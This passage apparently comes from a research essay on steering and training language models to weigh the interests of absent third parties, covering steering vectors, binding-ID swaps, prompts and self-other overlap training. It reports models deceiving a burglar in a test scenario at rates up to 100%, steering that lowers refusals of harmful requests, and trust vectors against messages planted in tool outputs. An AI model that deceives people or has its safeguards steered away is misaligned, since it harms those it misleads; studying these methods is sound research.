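| Exchanging binding IDs | Which person has which tag | Only for facts such as where people live |
| Naming the beneficiary in a prompt | How the model interprets the prompt | Not in the experiments below |
| Training on self-other overlap | Who counts as the "other" | No, beyond a change of name |

Steering at the words about one party has the best evidence, since it moved preferences between meaningless zones. For the aunt, a developer would have to find every word that refers to her, including pronouns, in a conversation that is mostly about the user. The vector might also make the model see her as caring, and so more likely to give in, instead of making the model care about her.

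The best vector may also depend on where in the conversation it is added. Lasnier and colleagues trained one set of trust vectors for the user's last turn and another for the assistant's reply. Both sets changed how trusting the replies were, but the cosine similarities between them were low. A vector that makes replies more caring may therefore be the wrong one to add at the aunt's name. To test whether position can separate two parties, a researcher could add the trust vectors at the user's turns and subtract them at tool outputs. If it can, the model should trust the user more and messages planted in the tool outputs less.

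Input-dependent steering chooses the vector according to what the model is processing. In the version that Wang and colleagues developed, each selected attention head has its own set of vectors:

1. The method sorts the activations from examples with the desired trait into a few clusters, and does the same for examples without it.
2. It pairs each cluster without the trait with one that has it, choosing pairs whose differences point in similar directions. Each difference between the centres of a pair is a possible steering vector.
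3. While the model runs, the method picks the vector that best suits the current activation. One variant finds the nearest cluster, and another picks the vector most closely aligned with the activation.

On a truthfulness test of six models, the second variant raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers by an average of 34.2%, compared with 16.2% for a similar method that uses one fixed vector.

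If the examples showed care for many people, the clusters might separate by who receives the care, but they could just as easily separate by topic or tone. Even if users and absent relatives had separate clusters, a conversation full of the user's worries would probably resemble the examples about users. The method would then steer the model toward caring about the user, for much the same reason an ordinary vector would.

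Jafari and colleagues train small changes to a model's attention weights. These changes stay fixed after training, but their effect on the attention between two tokens depends on what both tokens contain, so a model could in principle learn to attend more to whoever stands to lose. In a set of branching social stories, steering towards prosocial, antisocial or self-interested traits raised the overall score in five of six models, though some of the prosocial scores fell. The main comparisons did not vary who benefited. Jafari and colleagues also found that their method can make models refuse harmful requests less often, so in the aunt's case a steered model could write the threat.

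Swapping two people's binding IDs can make a model give one person's city as the other's, so it might also redirect the model's care from the user to the aunt. But a binding ID links a person to other facts in the text too, so after the swap the model might describe the aunt as behind on rent and the user as having the savings. A developer would need to change only the link between the attitude and its target, and no study has yet isolated such a link.

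A prompt is simpler than steering, and anyone can read it. It can also identify the beneficiary by role, for example as the person who owns the money. Wang and colleagues compared steering with prompts for four motives in the Dictator Game. A prompt that only named the kind of person the model should be raised the weights on these motives by 271.5% on average, compared with 292.1% for their best steering method. A prompt that also explained how such a person decides raised them by 459.5%. They treat this as an artificial upper limit, because the prompt tells the model the criteria for the choice.

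Prompts can also fail almost completely. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) tested models in a scenario where the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. A model counts as deceptive if it directs Bob to the wrong room. Asking the models to be honest to Bob lowered the rate of deception only from 73.6% to 73.2% in a Mistral model and left it at 100% in two larger models. The scenario also told the models to keep others from getting the object, so the request for honesty conflicted with an explicit goal. A prompt to protect the aunt would conflict with the user's request in the same way, and the healthcare results suggest that repeated requests would gradually override the prompt.

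### Training a model to treat self and other alike

Carauleanu and colleagues had more success with training that increases self-other overlap, the degree to which a model's activations are similar when it reasons about itself and about others. Researchers at the company AE Studio introduced this training in a post called *Self-Other Overlap*. The method was inspired by studies that link a similar overlap in the human brain to empathy and altruism.

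The training uses pairs of prompts. One says that Bob intends to steal an object and asks which room the model would recommend to Bob. The other says that the model itself intends to steal it and asks which room it would recommend to itself. The model has no reason to mislead itself, so the second prompt should produce honest activations. Training then reduces the average squared difference between the two sets of activations at one layer:

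L = (1/n) Σ (A_self,i − A_other,i)²

Deception in the burglar scenario fell to 17.3% in the Mistral model, 9.4% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2.7% in the 78-billion-parameter CalmeRys. The two larger models also stopped deceiving Bob in a new story about a treasure hunt, but the Mistral model still deceived him 99.7% of the time. The training had mostly taught the Mistral model something narrower than honesty towards others.

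The target this method supplies depends on who counts as the "other". In the training prompts, the "other" is always Bob, the person receiving the model's advice. In the aunt's case that person is the user, so the training might make the model more considerate of the user and do nothing for the aunt. Similarly, in the burglar scenario, an honest answer helps Bob steal the most valuable object in the house, and the scenario never mentions its owner. This omission doesn't matter for a study of deception, but it means the results don't show that the trained models are kinder to the people affected by their advice. A researcher could add the owner to the scenario and check whether the trained model protects her or helps Bob.

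*Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticizes the method for resting mainly on intuition and for depending on correctly identifying how a model represents itself and others. Other critics worry that the training could go too far and leave a model unable to separate its own wants from other people's. If a hungry person asked such a model for a sandwich, it might make one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested a related ability by asking where Bob thought an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. After training, the Mistral and Gemma models were still always right, and CalmeRys was right 95.2% of the time. The models could still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own, but the test didn't cover his wants.

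Critics also doubt that the overlap would last. A model that predicts a reward when someone else eats a cookie receives none, so ordinary reinforcement learning would weaken the prediction. Humans remain empathetic despite similar experience, so their brains may have some way of protecting the overlap, and a model would need one too.
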